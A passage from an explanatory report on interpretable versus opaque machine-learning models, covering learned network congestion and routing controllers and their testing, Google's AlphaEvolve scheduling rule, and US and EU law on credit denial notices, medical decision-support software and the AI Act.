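If a controller makes a poor decision about one packet, the sender can resend it, and the user will probably never notice. Engineers can measure speed, delay and losses over millions of packets, and go back to the old controller if the new one does worse. They can also write the goal as a formula, as NVIDIA's engineers did. Nobody is owed a reason for the path a packet took, whereas a prisoner might be owed one for a parole decision.

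Engineers can also recreate the same network traffic in a laboratory and run a different controller on it to see which works better. Medicine doesn't allow this comparison, because a doctor can't send the same pneumonia patient both home and to intensive care.

A single packet meets the first of Doshi-Velez and Kim's conditions for doing without explanation, because losing it has no significant consequences. A controller that manages all the traffic in a data centre doesn't meet that condition, because its failure could have significant consequences, so it would have to qualify on its track record. Its reward formula might also leave something out. NVIDIA's, for example, has no term for the price of renting a link or for whether a connection carries an emergency call.

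At least one large company, Huawei, has accepted an opaque controller. Yan and colleagues describe how it put a neural network in each switch (a device that connects machines) in its data centres. The neural network takes in 12 numbers about recent traffic and sets how long a queue may grow before the switch starts marking packets, which signals senders to slow down. It is rewarded for keeping the link busy and the queue short. In a data centre with about 300 machines, storage ran up to 20% faster than with well-tuned fixed settings.

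Huawei limited what could go wrong, though, by letting the neural network choose only from a fixed list of settings and keeping conventional rules for how senders respond to the warnings. This is strong evidence that efficiency can be enough for a narrow job, but weaker evidence that it would be enough for a neural network that freely controls where traffic goes.

### Metis and the fears of operators

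Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) write in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* that operators "firmly hold a general fear" of using neural networks for critical deployment. This is their own description, not a survey result, but they give plausible reasons for it. When a neural network performs badly, engineers cannot find the faulty part. They also find it hard to make exceptions. For example, if they want to move traffic off an expensive link, they do not know where to send it without disrupting the rest of the plan. Neural networks can also be too large and slow for phones and switches, which is a separate problem from interpretability.

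The researchers built a system called Metis to address these complaints. For controllers that act on local information, it turns the neural network into a decision tree. Their main example is Pensieve, which chooses the quality of each four-second piece of an online video from six options. Metis works as follows:

1. It runs the neural network and records what it observed and chose.
2. It trains a tree to make the same choices. If the tree drifts into unfamiliar situations, the neural network takes over, and Metis adds those choices to the training data.
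3. It gives more weight to situations where a bad choice would be costly. The weight is the reward the neural network expects minus the reward after the worst possible choice. If these are 10 and 2, the weight is 8, and if they are 10 and 9, it is 1.
4. It removes branches that add little.

The Pensieve tree had 200 end points and lost less than 0.6% on a measure of viewing quality. A tree for AuTO, which schedules data transfers in data centres, lost less than 2%. These losses are small compared with the neural networks' gains over earlier methods, which were about 14% for Pensieve and up to 48% for AuTO.

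If the operator runs the tree instead of the neural network, the tree is no longer a post-hoc explanation that could be unfaithful. But it is only moderately readable. With 200 end points, a typical decision takes around eight yes-or-no questions. An engineer could trace one decision easily but would struggle to keep the whole tree in mind.

Meng and colleagues also say that a tree trained from scratch is unlikely to perform as well. An accurate, readable model existed, but they needed a black box to find it. This supports both Rudin's view that such models are often available and the objection that they can be hard to find.

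Reading the tree helped the researchers improve the neural network. The tree's top branches depended on the quality of the previous piece of video, which existing methods did not use in this way. When the researchers gave that input more influence in the network, viewing quality rose by 5.1% on average.

Meng and colleagues also noticed that Pensieve almost never chose two of the middle options. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. Finding this fault only required counting the choices, and other researchers had already reported it. However, the tree was easier to repair than the neural network. Meng and colleagues added more examples of the two options to the tree's training data, and the new tree slightly outperformed the neural network. Training a tree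 took under 40 seconds, whereas retraining the neural network would have taken hours or days.

### Explaining decisions across a whole network

Metis has a different method for systems that plan for the whole network, such as RouteNet, which chooses paths for all the traffic at once. It represents the plan as a **hypergraph**, a set of points together with groups that can each contain any number of points. Here the points are links and the groups are paths. If one path uses links 2, 5 and 6 and another uses links 1, 3, 6 and 8, there are seven pairs of a path and a link. Metis gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights that minimise

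change in RouteNet's decisions + λ₁ × sum of the weights + λ₂ × indecision

Indecision is greatest when the weights are near 0.5. The second term pushes every weight towards zero, so a pair keeps a high weight only if RouteNet's plan would change without it. In one case, a link received a weight of 0.878 because it let traffic avoid a badly congested link elsewhere.

RouteNet still makes the routing decisions, so this is a post-hoc explanation, but the researchers tested whether it helps with a real task. An operator rerouting traffic by hand may have to choose between two alternative paths. A low weight where a path leaves the original one suggests that RouteNet had a good alternative there. In 750 comparisons, the weights indicated the faster path 72% of the time, and another 19% were borderline. That is better than guessing, but an operator who could test both paths first would do better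 to rely on the test.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their trees cannot faithfully copy neural networks with a memory of earlier inputs. They also tested only small neural networks, so it is unclear how well Metis would work on larger ones.

### Decision trees built for speed

NVIDIA also turned its neural network into decision trees, but did so for speed. A round trip in these data centres takes about 10 microseconds, so the engineers wanted each decision to take no more than 2. The table shows results with 64 connections on real hardware.

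| | Time per decision | Useful data delivered (share of capacity) | Packets lost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with memory | 450 microseconds | 33% | about 60,000 |
| Simpler neural network | 17 microseconds | 31% | about 60,000 |
| Decision trees | 0.9 microseconds | 86% | 1.6 |

The trees were 500 times faster than the original design. In a simulation that gave the simpler neural network and the trees the same decision time, both delivered 92%, so the trees' advantage came from their speed.

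Fuhrer and colleagues first tried a single small tree, like the one Metis uses, but a tree small enough to fit in the network card's memory did not perform well. They instead used up to ten trees, each up to four questions deep, and added their outputs to reach one decision, which is harder to follow than a single tree. To find out what the controller did, they gave it nine artificial situations and recorded how it changed the sending rate.

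| Previous state | Now under-used | Now on target | Now congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-used | × 1.05 | × 0.92 | × 0.89 |
| On target | × 1.10 | × 1.00 | × 0.90 |
| Congested | × 1.15 | × 1.07 | × 0.94 |

When traffic rises from a low level to the target, for example, the controller slows down by 8% before any congestion appears. An engineer can get a good idea of the controller's behaviour from these nine numbers, but the same test would work on a neural network. NVIDIA's choice is therefore evidence that simple models can be more efficient, but it is little evidence about whether engineers need to understand them.

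### How reliable learned controllers are

*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) compared three controllers trained by reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea) with two designed by people (Cubic and BBR). The comparison covered 6,270 connections over 404 hours on an emulated network, which passes real data through software that imitates network links.

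In steady conditions, the learned controllers used most of the available capacity, and Sage and Astraea kept delays much lower than Cubic and BBR. The learned controllers did badly when the researchers changed the capacity and the minimum delay every ten seconds. Astraea achieved less than half of the best possible speed, Sage did even worse, and Cubic did best. The learned controllers use the shortest delay or the highest speed they have observed as a reference, so if the data starts taking a longer route, Astraea treats the extra delay as congestion and slows down unnecessarily.

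The learned controllers also didn't always share capacity fairly. Astraea divided a link fairly between two connections when delays were similar to those in its training, but less fairly when both connections had longer delays. Orca's designers had argued that its reward and built-in rules would make it fair, yet in many tests one connection took more than twice as much capacity as the other. The readable controllers had faults too. BBR, for example, was very unfair when routers had room for long queues.

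Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, reached a more favourable conclusion about learned controllers. They trained a second program to vary a link's capacity to make a controller perform badly, with a limit on how sharply the capacity could change. They then ran every controller on every pattern of changes. The table compares the results under random changes with the worst results in any test.

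| | Capacity used, random | Capacity used, worst | Average queueing delay, random | Average queueing delay, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 96% | 83% | 13 ms | 72 ms |
| Canopy (learned) | 90% | 83% | 17 ms | 79 ms |
| Cubic | 95% | 76% | 12 ms | 51 ms |
| Vegas | 65% | 48% | 2 ms | 26 ms |
| Illinois | 99% | 80% | 15 ms | 55 ms |
| LP | 86% | 56% | 7 ms | 41 ms |

The learned controllers lost the least capacity but had the longest delays. They might suit a company that copies large files better than one that carries phone calls.

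These results are compatible with those of Mazilu and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues changed only the link's capacity and kept its own delay fixed, so they did not test the condition that Orca had handled badly. Their search also missed some of the worst cases. Orca performed worst on a pattern they had designed against Illinois, so none of the figures in the table is a true limit on how badly a controller can perform.

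### Finding the worst cases and guarding against them

A better search has to separate a controller's mistakes from conditions in which any controller would fail. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, do this by maximising regret:

regret = best result of any reference algorithm − result of the learned controller

The reference algorithms are established, human-designed ones that run under the same conditions as the learned controller. If a link fails completely, every algorithm scores close to zero, so the regret is also close to zero. If BBR sends 90 megabits per second and the learned controller sends only 40, the regret is 50.

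The researchers' system, REGUARD, found conditions in which three learned controllers performed 43% to 64% worse than the best reference. In one example, Sage reacted so strongly to occasional packet loss on a fast link that it sent 94% less data than BBR. Mazilu and colleagues had found Sage resistant to random loss, and the contrast shows how an average over many conditions can hide a severe failure in one of them.

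REGUARD then compares what the learned controller and the successful algorithm did at each step, and turns the differences into short rules. For example, a rule might stop the controller from cutting its rate sharply when losses are rare and the queue is short. If no rule applies, the controller's decision stands. The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the gap without harming performance in ordinary conditions. Retraining Sage on difficult conditions had only partly fixed the failure and had made performance in ordinary conditions worse.

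An operator can gain considerable assurance this way without understanding the neural network. But the search proves only that a loss of a certain size can occur. It rules out a much larger loss only if the search works well and the reference algorithms come close to the best possible result. It also covers only the conditions the operator lists as realistic.

Engineers also learned from the rules that Pensieve chose video quality that the connection could not sustain when capacity dropped, and that Park, which assigns jobs to servers, favoured slow servers that were already overloaded. Hè and colleagues note that a decision tree copied from a neural network tends to be least faithful in rare conditions, which is where such failures occur. An operator who used a Metis tree only to explain Pensieve could therefore miss these failures.

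### When a network failure cuts emergency calls

Resending a packet does not help if the whole network is down. On July 8, 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, home phone and internet services for about 26 hours, affecting some 12 million people. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, published by Canada's telecommunications regulator, explains that all these services, including emergency calls and public alerts, relied on the same core network. BTW Media's *The routing change that silenced a national network* reports that only some emergency calls got through, and that the regulator asked why emergency call centres had waited nearly four hours for a warning.

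During an upgrade, Rogers staff removed a filter that limited which routing information certain routers passed on. The CRTC (2024) found that this flooded the core routers with information and triggered the outage. BTW Media adds that those routers had no protection against overload. The outage did not involve a neural network.

The filter was a readable rule, and an engineer who checked the change could have worked out what removing it would do, but being able to understand a system does not ensure that anyone checks it in time. A limit on how much routing information the core routers accepted would probably have contained the mistake, whether a person or a program had made it. Rogers has since added such safeguards, according to the trade news site Cartt.ca.

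The outage also shows that the stakes depend on what a controller has authority to change. A congestion controller that misjudges one connection makes a download slower, while a program that can rewrite routing rules could cut off a country's emergency calls. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review led by Nokia Bell Labs, recommends separating proposing a change from carrying it out. A language model could suggest a new configuration, but other software would have to verify it, someone would have to authorise it, and it would have to be reversible. An opaque model could then safely make proposals, provided the checks were good enough to catch its mistakes.

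### Google's readable scheduling rule

Google uses a similar division of labour in its data centres. Its AlphaEvolve system uses language models to write and improve programs, and keeps the versions that score best. One of these programs helps Borg, the software that assigns Google's computing jobs to machines. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* says the aim was to reduce stranded resources, such as processors that sit idle because their machine has run out of memory. According to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), AlphaEvolve developed the program in a simulator built from records of past workloads, and Google then deployed it on all its machines.

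Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average and had been in use for over a year. The company says that the rule performs well and that its readable code makes it interpretable, predictable, and easy to debug and deploy. Meng and colleagues said operators found much the same qualities lacking in neural networks. These qualities matter even when no person is owed an explanation, because engineers must quickly repair a fault that could affect every data centre.

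Google's reasons are less useful for judging how much efficiency to give up for readability. The announcement gives no figures for a neural network doing the same job, so Google may not have had to give up any performance. In factory scheduling, a related field, readability seems possible without that loss. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, developed short programs that switch between standard rules, such as doing the quickest task next. These outperformed neural networks on public benchmarks. A manager could see which rule applied and when, but would find it harder to say why one of the conditions gave a measure of the remaining work a weight of −1.84.

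Google DeepMind (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a circuit from AlphaEvolve as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of AI chips. The design was probably easier to accept because engineers can check that a circuit gives the correct output before they manufacture it. They can't check a scheduling rule against every workload it will handle, so they have more reason to want code they can read when something goes wrong.

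## What the law requires for credit denials and medical software

The main American and EU laws on credit and medical software do not require an interpretable model. Credit laws require lenders to give a true explanation when they deny credit, while medical device laws mostly require evidence that the product works.

### The US duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to tell people why they did not get credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that denies credit must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

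The regulation and its official commentary, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, set these conditions:

- The lender must give the principal reasons. The CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.
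- It is not enough to tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently.

The explanation therefore has to be faithful, but it can be very incomplete. The law firm Debevoise similarly says in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that applicants are entitled to know the main factors behind a decision, but not how the model weighed all the factors together.

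### Acceptable and unacceptable denial notices

Suppose a lender uses a points score with a pass mark of 160, and an applicant scores 115. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. (The figures are invented.)

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
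|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of employment | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 25 | none |
| Total | 115 | 165 | 50 |

Late payments and debt hurt her application the most. The next table compares four notices the lender might send. Three of them use reasons from a sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*.

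| Reason in the notice | Acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income" | Yes | These are the two factors with the largest shortfalls |
| "You did not reach our minimum score" | No | It gives no specific reason |
| "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | No | The lender scored her debt relative to her income, not whether her income could support this loan |
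| "Length of residence" | No | She did better than average on this factor |

The third notice is wrong even though it is close to the truth. The CFPB says that lenders cannot just tick the closest reason on the form. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

People can make the same mistake without a model. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a steady income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal answered that that reason would be inaccurate and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead.

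Even an acceptable notice may not tell the applicant what to change. If the woman in the example had matched the others' payment record, she would have had 150 points and still failed. She could spend a year paying every bill on time, reapply and be denied because of her debt.

### Black boxes under the US rule

With a points score, a lender can read the reasons for a denial directly from the model. A neural network does not give separate points for each factor, so the lender needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP. When inputs interact, two reasonable methods could disagree about which factor mattered more, for example if the network penalises short employment only in people with high debt. The commentary allows other methods if they produce results substantially similar to those of the methods it describes, but the methods it describes all start from a score for each factor.

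The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations are approximations, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. This was close to Rudin's view, but the circular still allowed a black box if the lender could verify the reasons.

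The CFPB withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a 2023 circular about the misuse of sample forms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), in *Federal Agency Interpretation*, notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once, without disputing their conclusions, because it no longer wanted to issue such guidance. The duty is in the Act and the regulation, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires accurate reasons. A lender that uses a black-box model therefore has the same obligation as before, but less official advice about how to meet it.

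Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject in May 2026. The description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have confused the two.

Lenders may be able to avoid the problem by using additive models, which let them calculate each factor's contribution exactly. On FICO's data about home equity credit lines, one such model was as accurate as the black-box models.

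### The EU ruling on a €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about an Austrian woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

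According to the judgment on the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

An Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. The Vienna court then appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula and the value the company had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the company had applied the same formula to everyone.

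The Court of Justice took a different approach, which its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- Providing an algorithm is not enough by itself. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that a complex formula is not enough either, nor is a detailed description of every step.
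- It may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.
- If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

Following this approach, a lender could tell the woman with 115 points that it scored her payments, debt, employment and residence. It could also explain that she would have passed if both her payment record and her debt had been typical, but not with a typical payment record alone. That would be much more useful to her than the two phrases that satisfy the US rule.

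The ruling concerns whether the person understands the decision, which depends on the explanation as well as the type of model. A company could therefore meet this standard with a black box by changing the person's data, running the model again and reporting how the result changed. Sending a customer 46 graphs without explanation could fail it, even if the model is interpretable.

Before the ruling, Rudin wrote that the GDPR required only an explanation, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The words "actually applied" suggest that it must at least be accurate. Rudin also objects to explanations of the form "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt", because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person. That is a good reason to tell applicants about several possible changes.

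Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighted his sex. Letting a court examine secret information might have helped him. But the GDPR's rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so they usually would not apply when a doctor considers a model's output and then makes the decision.

### Medical software that escapes US device rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria, most of which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out:

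1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an EEG.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals or give them recommendations.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes networks that read X-rays and mammograms, even if they explain their results well. The fourth seems to favor interpretable models. For example, a nurse can review the ward's three-item score by checking the patient's age, confusion and blood pressure.

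In practice, the fourth criterion may require less than that. The FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding. It came out on January 29 and replaced a version from January 6. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends stating the software's purpose, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how developers built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review adds that the software should give doctors relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown.

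The developer of a neural network could provide all of this. A doctor might learn that the network was trained on 50,000 patients and that this patient's potassium result was missing, and still not know why the network classified the patient as high-risk. So it is unclear how far the exemption favours interpretable models. Large language models make this harder to judge, because the reasons they write may be convincing but not reflect how the model reached its answer.

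The 2026 guidance relaxed the rules in some ways. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will not enforce device rules against certain software that gives a single recommendation. National Law Review reports that the FDA also removed most of the language that automatically denied the exemption to software for urgent decisions. It will now consider time pressure and the level of automation when deciding whether a doctor can really review a recommendation. Considering these factors seems sensible, because clinicians in the X-ray experiment often missed flaws even when a heat map showed them.

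Under this exemption, software can reach hospitals without the FDA examining its accuracy if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations, so review by doctors partly replaces official testing. But doctors cannot find every fault by reading a model. Researchers found that the heart disease model NICE Framingham overestimated risk when they compared its predictions with patients' outcomes, and a doctor who read its weights would probably not have noticed the error.

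### Evidence for opaque devices

The FDA regulates software outside the exemption according to risk. Makers of the riskiest devices need full approval before selling them. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually take the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA can authorise a device even if its model is opaque. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* that the FDA had authorised 1,016 AI devices by October 2024, mostly for radiology and through the 510(k) route.

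In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. Class IIa is the lower of two medium-risk classes, and software goes in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation must assess the software before the maker can sell it. China requires clinical trials for most diagnostic AI.

These rules broadly follow London's principle that good evidence can justify using a model nobody understands, but regulators often accept weaker evidence than London wants. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that about 43% of FDA-authorised AI devices lack clinical validation data, and that only 28% have been tested prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive. The Swedish mammography trial provided much stronger evidence.

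Blackman and Veerapen suggested that doctors compare the patient with the training data. Doctors cannot do this for most AI medical devices, because manufacturers disclose the demographic diversity of the training data for fewer than 30% of them.

Regulators also differ on updates. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes, and the maker can then update the model within agreed limits. The EU generally requires a new assessment when the algorithm changes, and China requires makers to lock the algorithm after approval unless they apply to modify it. Strict rules reduce the risk that a hospital will rely on trial results for an older version, but they delay improvements.

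### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, systems for triaging emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Three articles are relevant to interpretability:

- *Article 13* requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and known risks.
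- *Article 14* requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.
- *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring interpretability, but a person can "interpret the output" without following the calculation. For example, a radiologist can interpret a risk score of 10 if the instructions explain that about one in 14 women with that score had cancer. The Act does not restrict the type of model, so a black box with good instructions and suitable explanation tools could probably comply.

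Article 86 covers a list of uses that includes credit scoring and emergency triage. It does not cover a system merely because the system is a medical device. Someone refused a loan could demand an explanation under Article 86, but a woman whose mammogram wrongly received a low score probably could not.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret "transparent enough".

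### Whether any law adopts Rudin's proposals

None of these laws includes the mandate Rudin proposes, or the weaker duty she proposes to report how accurate interpretable models are. Zhang and colleagues list "algorithm interpretability requirements" as a feature of Japan's device rules, but that phrase could mean anything from extra documentation to a limit on the type of model.

Colorado's law on automated decisions, one of the newest in America, includes neither proposal. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes rules the state adopted on November 19, 2026. Companies must tell people when they use automated decision systems and give further information within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can correct their data and ask for a human review, which the company can refuse if it shows that a review would not be commercially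 reasonable. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

US credit law used to have a rule partly similar to the mandate. Under the "effects test" in Regulation B, a lending practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that a lender could defend the practice by showing a business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative existed. Lenders therefore had a reason to look for other models that met the same need, much as Rudin wants them to look for interpretable ones.

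The CFPB removed this test in a rule published on April 22, 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The old test shows that a law can make a product's legality depend on whether a better alternative exists, but such a rule may not last if it rests on an agency's interpretation.

### Arguments for and against making them law

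The mandate would make existing rights easier to enforce. An official could check 10,000 denial notices from a points score by recalculating each one. If the notices came from a black box, the official would also have to decide whether the post-hoc explanation method was sound. In CK's dispute over an opaque score, more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, which then sent the case back to Vienna. If she had been able to see how the score was calculated, she could have spotted the contradiction herself.

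Legislators would first have to define "interpretable", which means different things in different fields. They could leave this to regulators, who might publish lists of accepted models, much as the CFPB publishes sample notices. A list for credit might include points scores and short rule lists. Regulators would also have to decide how close two models must be to count as "equally accurate", and the kidney study showed that a difference of 1.3 percentage points can matter.

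It is also unclear what should happen when an interpretable model appears after a black box is in use. Suppose researchers published one that matched Transpara on stored mammograms. Under a strict mandate, clinics might have to replace a system tested in a large trial with one that nobody had tried in a screening programme. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the new model to achieve similar results in a comparable trial first, but someone would have to pay for that trial.

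Like London, Debevoise points out that human decisions are opaque too. This is a good argument against requiring a complete account of every automated decision, but a weaker one against the mandate, which would not make lenders go back to loan officers.

The most serious objection is probably Rudin's own warning that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from useful work. She gives the example of BreezoMeter, whose air quality model Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars, but Rudin thinks BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to make its models transparent.

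That might have been no loss here, since the government's free air quality index would have given a reliable result. But the same rule could deter a company with a better product. ScreenPoint, for example, might not have invested in Transpara if a free model could later force it off the market.

The duty to report carries less of this risk, because a company could still sell its black box. The duty would also fit into existing procedures for medical devices. Regulators could ask the maker to report how its best interpretable model performed on the same test patients. If regulators could also examine the data, they would be better able than a hospital to notice a careless attempt at building that model.

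The work required would depend on the type of data. An analyst could probably fit several interpretable models to a table of laboratory results in a few days. For mammograms, the maker might need radiologists to mark images by hand, as they did for IAIA-BL. Regulators could start with models that use tables, where searching for an interpretable model takes little work and is more likely to succeed.
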